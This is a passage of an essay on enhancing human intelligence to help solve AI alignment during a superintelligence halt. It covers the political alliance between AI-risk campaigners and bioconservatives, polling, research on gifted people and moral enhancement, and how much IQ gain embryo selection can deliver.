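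The equality objection is that expensive enhancement could widen the gap between rich and poor. According to *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026), Orchid Health charges $2,500 to screen each embryo, and a cycle of fertility treatment starts at about $15,000, so screening five embryos costs at least $27,500. Nucleus sells a package for about $40,000. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's ethics and practice committees concluded in December 2025 that this kind of screening was unproven and that clinics should not yet use it, so the rich may be paying for very little for now. If the methods improve, enhanced children could earn more than others and spend the money on enhancing their own children, widening the gap with each generation.

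Hughes answers that enhancement should be available to everyone. In an essay for Gizmodo, he predicted that unmodified people in the future would care less about who was posthuman than about who was trying to deny others access. Public funding would help, but it couldn't give every child an advantage over every other child. If ten children compete for one university place, nine will miss out, however intelligent they all are. Children would still benefit from the medicines and inventions that a more intelligent population produced.

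Supporters of enhancing humans first can also answer that everyone would benefit if a small enhanced group solved alignment, just as patients benefit from their doctors' training without having it themselves. But that group would have great influence over whether and how to build a superintelligence. Elected governments could keep the final decision and treat the researchers as advisers, but they might have no good way to judge the advice.

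## How supporters and opponents of enhancement campaign together

Bioconservatives now campaign against superintelligence alongside some of the people whose hopes for human enhancement most alarm them. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for a ban on superintelligence among many other things. So did Joe Allen, who spent five years attacking transhumanism on *War Room*, the podcast of Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

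The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Max Tegmark, organised the declaration and an earlier statement against superintelligence. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Senator Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that these new allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

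### Why populists see one enemy

Bannon thinks AI developers are playing God. "We are summoning the demon", he said in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, and he regards AI as one part of a larger transhumanist project. At the National Conservatism Conference in 2025, the conservative activist Rachel Bovard called transhumanism "an existential threat to human dignity" and compared "genetic optimization" and "bio enhancement" to eugenics and child sacrifice. Her objection would apply to Benson-Tilsen's programme as much as to the AI it is meant to protect people from.

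Allen worked as a concert rigger before he became *War Room*'s transhumanism editor and wrote *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. The journalist Grayson Quay also attacks transhumanism in *The Transhumanist Temptation* (2025). In an interview with Nicole Shanahan, described by Blaze Media, Allen defined transhumanism as the drive to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". Shanahan gave laboratory-made eggs and brain chips as examples, both of which interest supporters of enhancement.

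According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen was never convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin, the danger that brought MIRI into politics. He still found the warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on. He told Shanahan that talk of "god-like" AI was probably a sales pitch. Because Allen fears what the makers of superintelligence will do to human nature, a convincing proof that it was safe would not answer his objection. It would answer the objection of Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear that superintelligence will kill everyone.

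Bovard may not want a halt. She welcomes AI as a tool in medicine and transport, and wants the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries in developing it.

### What the two joint texts say

The earlier text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, came out on 22 October 2025. Its signatories included Bannon, Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In one sentence, the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. It does not mention enhancement, merger or gene editing.

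Someone who wants enhancement first can sign this without giving anything up. Enhanced researchers might produce the scientific consensus it requires, though ordinary researchers or AI could also produce it. The requirement of public support is more of a problem, because a large bloc of voters who regard superintelligence as a demon could withhold that support however good the science was.

The declaration of March 2026 repeats both conditions as one of 33 principles, which range from off-switches to the protection of children. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it. None of the principles mentions enhancement, merger or gene editing, but the preamble comes close: "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." Signatories can interpret this differently. Someone at MIRI could say that a few thousand cleverer researchers would not alter humanity.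 Ryan T. Anderson, who heads the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center and also signed, could reasonably say that designing such people would begin to alter it. The organisations that signed include London Futurists, which has long discussed transhumanist ideas, and *The New Atlantis*, a journal that often publishes critics of enhancement.

One principle states that developers should not design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". This could restrict brain emulation, perhaps unintentionally. A successful emulation would be software, and it would deserve personhood if any software did. If a court counted emulations as AI systems, a law based on this principle would rule out one of the main routes to merger and the method that Soares once suggested researchers pursue during a halt.

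### Agreeing to argue later

The declaration grew out of a secret meeting in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 people came without knowing who else would be there. The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. This also excluded some well-known supporters of merger, including Musk and Altman, who had endorsed the institute's previous principles in 2017.

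Allen told Nguyen that he was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed. Even the declaration's least popular position had 94 percent approval among those present. The principles unsurprisingly avoid enhancement, which would have split the room. Emilia Javorsky, one of the organisers, kept hearing participants say that they would never have the luxury of debating their other differences unless they got AI right.

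Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to enhancement. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they offer to "shake hands" with people who dislike the idea. Once the threat of immediate death has passed, they write, there will be time to argue about whether enhancement "should be illegal or subsidized".

However, waiting favours one side or the other, depending on what the law already allows. In the United States it favours supporters of enhancement, because parents can already buy embryo screening for intelligence and companies can go on selling it while the allies avoid the subject. Yudkowsky and Soares also continue to recruit scientists and funders. In countries that already forbid embryo editing, waiting favours the bioconservatives. This is a problem for anyone relying on enhanced children, because a child takes decades to become a researcher, and each year in which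 nobody may use a method adds about a year to the halt that the children are supposed to end.

### Where the alliance shows strain

In October 2023, before this alliance existed, Allen publicly debated three speakers, including the prominent transhumanists Max More and Natasha Vita-More. Humanity Plus' *Philosophy*, which announced the debate, called him Bannon's "anti-transhumanist attack dog". He has nevertheless interviewed Soares about the risk of extinction for *War Room*. Émile Torres, who attacks Yudkowsky and Soares from the left in Truthdig, treats their transhumanism as a reason not to listen to them about AI safety at all.

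The psychologist Geoffrey Miller tried to unite the two camps against a common enemy, but his description of that enemy included people on his own side. At the conference where Bovard spoke, he said superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He also said that rationalists, the community around LessWrong that includes many of MIRI's supporters, shared a faith in AI as a new god. When he posted the text on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, one reader who had expected to applaud an attempt to find common ground objected that much of the talk demonised people associated with AI, including much of the AI safety community.

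The clearest break so far has been over party politics. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, helped create Humans First, named after a phrase of Allen's. Humans First began in March 2026 with separate coalitions for the left and the right. Spitfire News met a man at the group's New York town hall who had become interested after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

In April Humans First became a purely conservative organisation, apparently in part because critics on the right had called it a front for effective altruism. Its chair, Amy Kremer, had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Allen left because he wanted to work with both sides.

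The group's demands are also much more modest than MIRI's. The New Republic quotes a May 2026 letter, signed by Bannon, in which Humans First thanked Trump for considering an order to vet potentially dangerous AI models before release. The group has since concentrated on stopping data centres. Allen remains an effective speaker. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, judged that he dominated a September debate with the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, in which he called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants". But vetting models or blocking a data centre in New Jersey falls far short of a worldwide halt, and people who support those measures may not support a halt.

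Many religious conservatives opposed embryo screening long before they worried about AI. The Vatican's *Dignitas Personae* (2008) condemns discarding embryos after genetic tests and using genetic engineering for enhancement. In 2024 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, urged its members to use only reproductive technologies that respect the value of every embryo. But the right is divided on this too. In February 2025 Trump signed an order intended to make fertility treatment cheaper and easier to get, which should help screening companies because their business depends on that treatment.

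### What the public accepts

Americans are much more willing to ban superintelligence than to enhance intelligence. The table shortens three survey questions. The Pew Research Center asked the first two, and the third comes from the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), which surveyed 1,004 likely voters.

| Date | Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2018 | Is changing a baby's genes to make it more intelligent an appropriate use of medical technology, or does it take technology too far? | 19% | 80% |
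| November 2021 | Would widespread use of brain chips that let people process information faster and more accurately be a good or a bad idea for society? | 13% | 56% |
| February 2026 | Should governments prohibit superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build and control it safely, and the public strongly supports it? | 69% | 9% |

Public support depends heavily on a treatment's purpose. In the 2018 survey, 72 percent thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. People also seem more comfortable with choosing embryos than with editing them. Michelle Meyer and colleagues, in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023), asked Americans to imagine free and safe ways to improve a child's chance of attending a top university. About 38 percent said they would probably use embryo screening, compared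 with 28 percent for gene editing and 68 percent for a course to prepare for the entrance test.

These figures can't be compared directly with Pew's, because whether people would use something for their own child is a different question from whether they think it is right. They do suggest that a fair number of parents would use embryo screening if it worked, even in a country where most people disapprove of designing clever babies.

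The figures on superintelligence warrant some caution, because the organisation that asked the question campaigns for the ban. It asked whether people agreed with wording from its own declaration, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. Still, the gap between 69 and 9 percent is too large to be explained by this alone. In the same survey, 73 percent of Trump voters and 89 percent of Harris voters preferred keeping humans in charge of AI to developing it quickly with few rules.

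An earlier poll by the institute is less lopsided than its president, Tegmark, made it sound. In Hardin's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Tegmark says that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The same announcement reports that 5 percent support unregulated development, so Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent, including people with no opinion. Only 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

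None of these questions is about whether people would accept enhancement as the way to end a halt. Someone who dislikes parents buying an advantage for their child might object less to a public programme to produce safety researchers, or might find it more sinister. But for now, a politician who proposed banning superintelligence would probably lose few votes by also proposing to ban editing babies for intelligence.

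### What supporters of enhancement could lose

Suppose governments have a 10 percent chance of agreeing to a halt if religious conservatives stay out of the campaign, and a 25 percent chance if they join. Suppose also that the conservatives sometimes win a worldwide ban on enhancement as part of the same deal.

| | Halt, enhancement legal | Halt, enhancement banned | No halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 10% | 0% | 90% |
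| Alliance, with an enhancement ban in 40 percent of halts | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| Alliance, with an enhancement ban in 80 percent of halts | 5% | 20% | 75% |

With these numbers, the alliance makes a halt with legal enhancement more likely if fewer than 60 percent of halts also ban enhancement. Above that point, supporters of enhancement give up some of their chance of the future they want for a better chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares should accept even the last row, because they expect everyone to die without a halt, but people should reject it if they think the danger of extinction is small and want enhancement mainly for the medicines and inventions it might bring.

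The outcome in the middle column would still be a serious loss for Yudkowsky and Soares. Ordinary researchers could keep studying alignment, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect them to solve it. The halt would have to last indefinitely, with no plan for ending it, and it might collapse before anyone was ready.

The loss would be much smaller if only a few countries banned enhancement, because an enhancement programme needs just one country willing to host it. If the United States banned enhancement, supporters would lose money, clinics and probably years of work, but they could move abroad. A halt to AI, however, fails if one country with enough computing power ignores it. If governments added the enhancement ban to the treaty that halted AI and had the same inspectors enforce both, supporters might have no country to move to.

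The effect of a ban would also depend on which methods it covered. Allies who object to discarding embryos would forbid embryo selection but might allow gene therapy for adults. Allen's objection to going beyond the human also applies to enhancing adults and to implants. In either case, an exemption for medicine would let researchers develop many of the same techniques to treat disease while hoping for the law to change.

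Supporters of enhancement could therefore protect most of what they want by ensuring that any treaty covers only AI. MIRI's draft agreement does this by restricting AI research and the scale of training. But if opponents of enhancement asked during the negotiations for a treaty that covered more than AI, supporters would have to start the argument about enhancement that they had offered to postpone.

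## Would more intelligent people be wiser and safer?

Even if enhancement stayed legal, its supporters would still have to show that it makes AI less dangerous. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks it probably would, but *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification, his term for enhancement) collects every reason he could find to expect that smarter people would bring a fatal AI closer. He thinks many of these reasons are wrong or misleading as he presents them, but some give him "real pause".

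### How more brainpower could speed up the wrong research

Benson-Tilsen divides research on making AI more capable into Red and Blue. Red research takes ideas that already work and applies them on a huge scale, as companies do when they train their largest models. Blue research looks for new ideas, often with only theory and an ordinary computer. A Red project is the most likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given moment, but Blue research does more over decades to bring superintelligence closer. Inspectors can find a Red project by its chips, electricity use and heat, but they would struggle to find Blue research or even define it.

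Enhancement would speed up Blue research most, because it most needs new ideas. Red research depends more on money and hardware, but its companies can use their money to attract talent and might recruit enhanced people. Children who grew up hearing both that AI might kill everyone and that AI companies pay very well might take the jobs, as many gifted people do now. The companies might also work faster because they fear that enhanced people would overtake them or shut them down.

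The problem would remain even under a halt. Suppose that building a superintelligence takes 100,000 chips today, that inspectors can find any group of more than 100, and that Blue researchers halve the number needed every two years. The number needed would fall to 100 in about 20 years. If enhancement doubled the researchers' speed, that would take about 10 years, and the halt would fail about 10 years sooner.

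Regulators would gain less from enhancement because they mostly need time. Officials have to learn about the danger, understand it, and negotiate with other governments, all while distracted by other business. Most of them are already adults, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that people now alive will get much enhancement. He compares regulating AI to policing tax evasion and media piracy, where enforcement can collapse once the evaders get far enough ahead.

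Alignment researchers might also gain less from greater intelligence than AI developers would. Developers can try something, see whether it works and combine it with other people's ideas, so many of them can work at once. Alignment researchers often learn only that an approach can't work, and each of them has to absorb this before choosing what to try next. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects a few extremely intelligent people to help alignment, while AI development would also benefit from a large number of fairly intelligent ones. Alignment also takes patience, humility and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas, which have less to do with IQ than technical problem-solving does.

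In an earlier example, a dangerous superintelligence was 10 years away and a safe one 30, so governments had to hold AI back for 20 years. If enhancement doubles the speed of both AI development and alignment research, that wait falls to 10 years. But if it doubles the speed of AI development and makes alignment research only 10 percent faster, a dangerous superintelligence becomes possible in 5 years and a safe one in about 27, so the wait grows to about 22 years. When AI development doubles in speed, enhancement shortens the wait only if it makes alignment research more than 20 percent faster.

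### Clever people who ignore the danger

One commenter on the essay estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, later lowering the figure to six or seven million. The commenter argued that almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago they might simply not have thought about it, but the commenter found that excuse less plausible now. The commenter concluded that "strategic competence", roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and what to do about them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancing intelligence would not fix humanity's worst weakness, and it would give people more and harder problems to mishandle.

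Benson-Tilsen tentatively replied that strategic competence belongs with wisdom, deep empathy and skill at organising large numbers of people. Each seems to require high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. In his view, greater intelligence lets people who have those traits do much more with them, while people who lack them can compensate only partly and inefficiently through intelligence and hard work. He therefore thinks enhancement is valuable, and that it is equally important to learn how upbringing, culture or genetics could supply the other traits.

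The commenter's figures don't quite show that intelligence is unimportant. If one in 10,000 highly intelligent people worked on the danger from AI, and one in a million of everybody else, highly intelligent people would be a hundred times as likely to work on it, even though almost none of them did. Some of them may also have considered the danger and disagreed, or left it to specialists. But if only one enhanced person in 10,000 had the other traits needed for good strategic judgement, a programme that enhanced a thousand people would probably produce nobody who had it.

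### Making people better as well as cleverer

Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. The result would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that humanity is in a similar position, and that people therefore need moral enhancement as well as more intelligence.

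In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu restate their argument, which begins with the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many. Scientific progress gives more people access to more destructive tools, and cleverer people would speed it up. If one person in 100,000 would end the world given the means, there is about a 1 percent chance that someone would do it when 1,000 people have the means, and it is practically certain when a million do.

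Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, using drugs or genetic changes if education is not enough. They doubt that intelligence can do this, because a good person must be motivated to do what is right as well as know what it is, and people often do what they know is wrong.

Benson-Tilsen also believes that harming is easier than helping, but he concludes that people need more intelligence because helping is the harder task. His conclusion fits if a halt reliably prevents any one group from building a superintelligence. Without such a halt, a few people with bad motives could undo everyone else's good ideas, so Persson and Savulescu's conclusion fits better.

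Their main critic, the British philosopher John Harris, rejects the premise. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he points to a passenger who tackled a bomber on a flight to Detroit in December 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board within moments. Harris thinks education and clearer thinking are the only moral enhancements that have been shown to work. Racism, for example, rests largely on false beliefs, which people can correct. A drug that weakened racial aversion might also weaken the aversion people ought to feel towards torturers. Making people kinder also wouldn't prevent the many disasters that come from incompetence. Harris also fears that such drugs could take away the freedom to do wrong, without which he sees no virtue in doing right.

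Persson and Savulescu answer that the passenger needed a rare opportunity, while opportunities to kill are always present. They add that decent people already find some acts psychologically impossible, and that this doesn't make them less free. Harris had accused them of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold, but they say they want moral and cognitive enhancement at the same time, partly because it might take cleverer scientists to invent moral enhancement.

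The dispute continued in 2016 over the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. Persson and Savulescu (2016) defended it in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, arguing that sparing the victims justifies the loss of freedom. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, discussed the difference between improving morality and making people more eager to be moral. This difference would matter a lot in a team designing a superintelligence, because someone with mistaken ideas about what is good can do more damage if they are eager to act on them.

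Harris and his opponents may also be separating cognitive and moral enhancement too sharply. In *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018) argue that thinking and morality affect each other. A longer attention span can improve how people treat others, and dealing with other people can improve how they think.

The practical difficulty for the enhancement-first position is that nobody knows how to make people good. Persson and Savulescu admit that techniques for moral enhancement are not imminent and could come too late. In *New cause area*, a March 2026 post, Benson-Tilsen says that personality seems significantly harder to model genetically than intelligence. One commenter on the post suggested a charity that would offer free cognitive enhancement to people who also agreed to moral enhancement, but conceded that somebody would have to define moral improvement.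 A dictator might define it as obedience, and Benson-Tilsen would oppose any work on a polygenic score for obedience.

### What studies of intelligent people have found

Psychologists know a good deal about what exceptionally able children go on to achieve, but much less about whether they become wise or good. The largest body of evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow direct at Vanderbilt University. According to Vanderbilt University (2022), the study has followed more than 5,000 people since 1971. Most took the SAT, an American university entrance test, years before the usual age, and several hundred reached scores that only one child in 10,000 achieves before 13.

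*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reviews the results, including a comparison of more than 2,300 participants in the top 1 percent for ability, divided into four groups by their scores at 13. At least 25 years later, members of the highest group were more likely than those of the lowest to have doctorates, patents and scientific publications. Extra ability therefore seems to keep helping well above the average, as the enhancement-first position requires. But the estimated IQs of the one-in-10,000 group start at around 160, well below Benson-Tilsen's target of 205.

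Ability didn't determine what these people did with their lives. By age 50, 12 percent of the 677 participants assessed had become eminent in their careers. The participants' interests and values at 13 were fairly stable over the next 15 to 20 years, and helped predict whether they would excel in science, the humanities or something else. They also varied as much as other people in how much time they wanted to spend working. If 12 percent of enhanced children became eminent and one in ten of those chose alignment, producing 100 eminent alignment researchers would require enhancing more than 8,000 children.

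Lubinski and Benbow also describe 714 doctoral students at leading American science departments. Those who became leaders in their fields by age 50 had scored higher than the rest on self-confidence and dominance early in their studies. These traits help in running a laboratory but are less reassuring in someone who might be tempted to seize power.

Benson-Tilsen has wondered whether loneliness and bad experiences at school push some gifted children towards building AI, though he doesn't know how common this is. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review of earlier research, reports that gifted children in general are about as satisfied with life as other children, with an average difference of about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

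Research on cooperation is more encouraging. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. Garett Jones (2008) compared experiments at many American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) grouped players by intelligence and had them play repeatedly. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first, but the more intelligent group learned to cooperate far more. Intelligence made the most difference when players had to give up a quick gain to avoid a larger loss later. The more intelligent players apparently cooperated because they saw that it would benefit them, so the finding may not apply to someone about to control a superintelligence, who might never need anyone's cooperation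 again.

Intelligence also helps people predict events, but other things matter too. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) scored more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 world events. The more accurate forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics, and they revised their forecasts more often. Training in probability and working in teams also improved accuracy. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the typical forecaster scored higher than about 70 percent of the public on intelligence tests, and the very best forecasters scored higher than about 80 percent. The difference is only about five IQ points, so much of the best forecasters' advantage probably came from factors other than intelligence.

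The enhanced researchers would above all need to stop favouring their own ideas, and the evidence that intelligence helps with this is mixed. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak report that more intelligent people were less prone to almost every bias they studied. But when people wrote down arguments about a disputed issue, they produced more for their own position than against it, and those who scored high on open-minded thinking were no fairer than the rest. Earlier work by Stanovich's group found that intelligence made little difference to this bias either.

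*Susceptibility to poor arguments* had people judge fallacies that either supported or opposed their own attitudes. Better reasoners recognised more fallacies of both sorts, and their advantage was greatest with the ones that supported their own views. The study found no sign that they used their skill to defend what they already believed.

The two findings may be compatible. A fallacy is a definite mistake, and a good reasoner can spot it even in an argument whose conclusion they like. But there is no correct number of arguments that a fair-minded person should think of for each side. If intelligence reduces this bias mainly where there is a right answer, it will help least with the parts of alignment where nobody can check the answer.

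### A chosen team or enhancement for everyone

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" who are visibly altruistic from the start. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be available to anyone. He thinks restricting it to good people would be largely impossible, and that trying to would cause justified conflict. This assumption makes his case harder to prove, because he has to show that enhancement reduces the danger even when some enhanced people are selfish or reckless.

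| | Chosen team | Enhancement for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Power grabs | A small, united group could seize control | Enhanced people can restrain one another, but more of them could help build dangerous AI |
| Selection errors | A few bad choices could ruin the project | Nobody vets anyone, so some enhanced people will have bad motives |
| Fairness | Most people benefit only if the team succeeds | Any family can benefit directly once prices fall |

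Vetting would have to be very good to keep dangerous people off the team. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates would abuse their power, and that the examiners reject 90 percent of these and 10 percent of the others. They pass 810 sound candidates and 10 dangerous ones. If they then choose 50 people at random from those who passed, the team has a 47 percent chance of including at least one dangerous member. If clever candidates are better at deceiving the examiners, so that half of the dangerous ones pass, the chance rises to 95 percent. The institution would therefore have to be safe even if a few of its members were dangerous.

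Choosing altruistic people in advance is also possible only if the enhancement works on adults, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. A programme that began with embryos would have to raise a large group of enhanced children, wait for their characters to show, and invite some of them to join the team. The rest would be free to work for AI companies, if the halt still allowed such companies to exist. Selecting a team this way would therefore carry many of the risks of wider enhancement.

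Even if enhancement were meant for everyone, a few people would get it first. Benson-Tilsen worries that the first parents to use a controversial technology might be unusually reckless or overconfident, and might pass these traits on to their children. The first enhanced people might also form a close community, make the same mistakes as one another, and persuade everyone else to trust them with AI. He wants the methods to become cheap, legal and widespread, and wants a diverse liberal democracy to develop them first.

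One commenter on *New cause area* feared that if Bulgaria embraced enhancement and Romania banned it, Bulgarians would see Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much, and grow up in such different places, that no clear line would separate them from other children. He is probably right if the gains are modest, but the IQs of a group averaging 205 would hardly overlap with everyone else's.

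He also wants to keep his reasons for promoting enhancement separate from parents' reasons for using it. He thinks parents who choose enhancement should do so for their child's sake, and that nobody should press them to do it for humanity's. This protects the children's freedom better than a programme that raises them to solve alignment, but it also means nobody could count on the children to work on alignment.

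### Beyond the human range

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people with essentially the same brains as everyone else would have essentially the same motives. Lubinski and Benbow's research on gifted children gives this limited support, since the children's interests and ambitions vary much as other people's do. But Benson-Tilsen, in an overview of enhancement methods, calls for many people seven standard deviations above the average in intelligence, and nobody has studied a group like that.

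At that distance, weak correlations between traits could become important. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen cites a correlation of about 0.2 between IQ and autism, which is too weak to notice in most people. If it reflected shared genes and stayed the same at much higher intelligence, genetic changes that raised intelligence by seven standard deviations would raise autistic traits by about 1.4 standard deviations (0.2 times 7). The average enhanced person would then have more of these traits than about 92 percent of people do now, compared with about 66 percent if intelligence rose by only two standard deviations.

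Autism is not a moral failing, but the same calculation applies to any trait that shares genes with intelligence, including empathy or the desire for power. If intelligence shares genes with patience, enhancement could also make people more patient. Benson-Tilsen points out that geneticists could leave out variants with known side effects, or select against the side effects directly. But they can do this only for traits they can measure, and the traits that would matter most in the designer of a superintelligence are among the hardest to measure. This is a good reason to enhance people in small steps and see how each generation turns out, though every extra generation would lengthen the halt by decades.

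Enhanced people could have the same motives as everyone else and still be dangerous, because nobody else would be able to keep watch on them. One LessWrong commenter argued that anyone who fears machines smarter than people should also be uneasy about people with IQs above 300 who still had a normal desire for status. Ordinary people want status, favour their families and resent insults, and other people keep them in check partly by noticing what they are doing. Benson-Tilsen's list includes the worry that society would be worse at telling when enhanced people were lying or mistaken, and worse at teaching them its values.

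## Choosing embryos for intelligence: how large the gain is

Embryo selection is the only genetic method of enhancement that parents can already buy. It adds a few IQ points on average, so it would not produce anyone very different from people today. The gain can be estimated from the number of embryos a couple has and how well a polygenic score predicts the differences between siblings.

### From egg to chosen embryo

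In vitro fertilisation (IVF) begins with hormones that make a woman's ovaries ripen many eggs at once. Doctors collect the eggs, and an embryologist fertilises them and grows the embryos for five or six days. The embryologist then takes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which would form the placenta, and freezes the embryo. A laboratory copies and reads the DNA in those cells, and a company uses the results to calculate each embryo's polygenic score. The parents decide which embryo a doctor should thaw and transfer to the womb.

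Nothing in this process alters the DNA. Parents can only choose among the combinations of their own genes that chance has produced.

Clinics have tested embryos for single mutations and for missing or extra chromosomes for over two decades, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. More recently, reading variants across an embryo's whole genome became affordable, which made polygenic scores possible. In 2019, Genomic Prediction became the first company to sell this kind of screening, according to D'Agostino.

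### Building a score and testing it on siblings

To build a score for intelligence, geneticists collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. For each genetic variant, they separately estimate how much higher or lower people score per copy. Nearly all the effects are tiny. If one variant adds 0.02 IQ points per copy and another subtracts 0.01, an embryo with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 0.03 points from the pair. A computer adds up these effects over as many as several million variants.

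Geneticists describe a score's accuracy by R², the share of the variation in IQ that it explains, which ranges from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a score that predicts everyone's IQ exactly. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities* reports a best result among unrelated people of 11 percent for cognitive abilities. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, followed 10,000 white British children and found that their scores explained almost none of the variation in infancy but 12 percent by early adulthood. A company that selects embryos today will therefore have to wait about twenty years to test its predictions properly.

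A score's accuracy among unrelated people can also be misleading. Suppose a variant with no effect on intelligence is common in a region with excellent schools. A study of unrelated people would attribute the schools' effect to the variant. But two sisters from that region probably go to the same school, whichever version each inherited, so comparing them removes most of the error. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* explains that genetic differences between siblings come almost entirely from chance, whereas families differ from one another in systematic ways. Embryos from one couple are potential siblings, so only the part of a score's accuracy that comes from direct genetic effects, the effects of the child's own genes, helps in choosing between them.

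### The formula

The expected gain in IQ points is

gain = 15 × (expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws) × √(R² / 2)

where *n* is the number of embryos and R² counts only direct genetic effects. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The middle term is how far the best of *n* embryos usually stands above the average one. If someone repeatedly draws five numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the five will average 1.16. With ten numbers it will average 1.54. The division by 2 is there because siblings share so much of their DNA that only about half of the population's genetic variation appears among the children of one couple.

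If a score has an R² of 0.10, and half of that variance is among one couple's embryos, the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points (√0.05 × 15). Choosing the best of five embryos would gain 1.16 standard deviations, or 3.9 points, and choosing the best of ten would gain 5.2.

| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.20 | R² = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
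| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 16.8 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain. Choosing from ten embryos instead of two nearly triples the gain, but doubling the gain from ten would take about 600 embryos. Improving the genetic score used to rank the embryos helps more, though the score has to explain four times as much of the variation in intelligence to double the gain.

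The formula makes several assumptions:

- The embryos' scores follow a bell curve, and the effects of the variants simply add up.
- The parents are no more alike genetically than two strangers. If they resemble each other in the relevant genes, as couples of similar intelligence may, their embryos vary less and the gain is smaller.
- The score is as accurate for this couple's children as it was for the people in the test.
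- The parents choose by predicted IQ alone, and the embryo they choose becomes a baby.

The gain is also relative to the couple's average embryo. It isn't relative to the parents or to the rest of the population.

The gain is also an average, and individual children vary widely around it. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) calculated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the scores of the time. They also checked their reasoning on the grown children of 28 large families, using height, which is easier to predict. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five. For IQ, if siblings correlate at about 0.5, a child chosen from ten embryos using a score with an R² of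 0.20 would still have nearly a one-in-four chance of falling below the family average.

### Herasight's score

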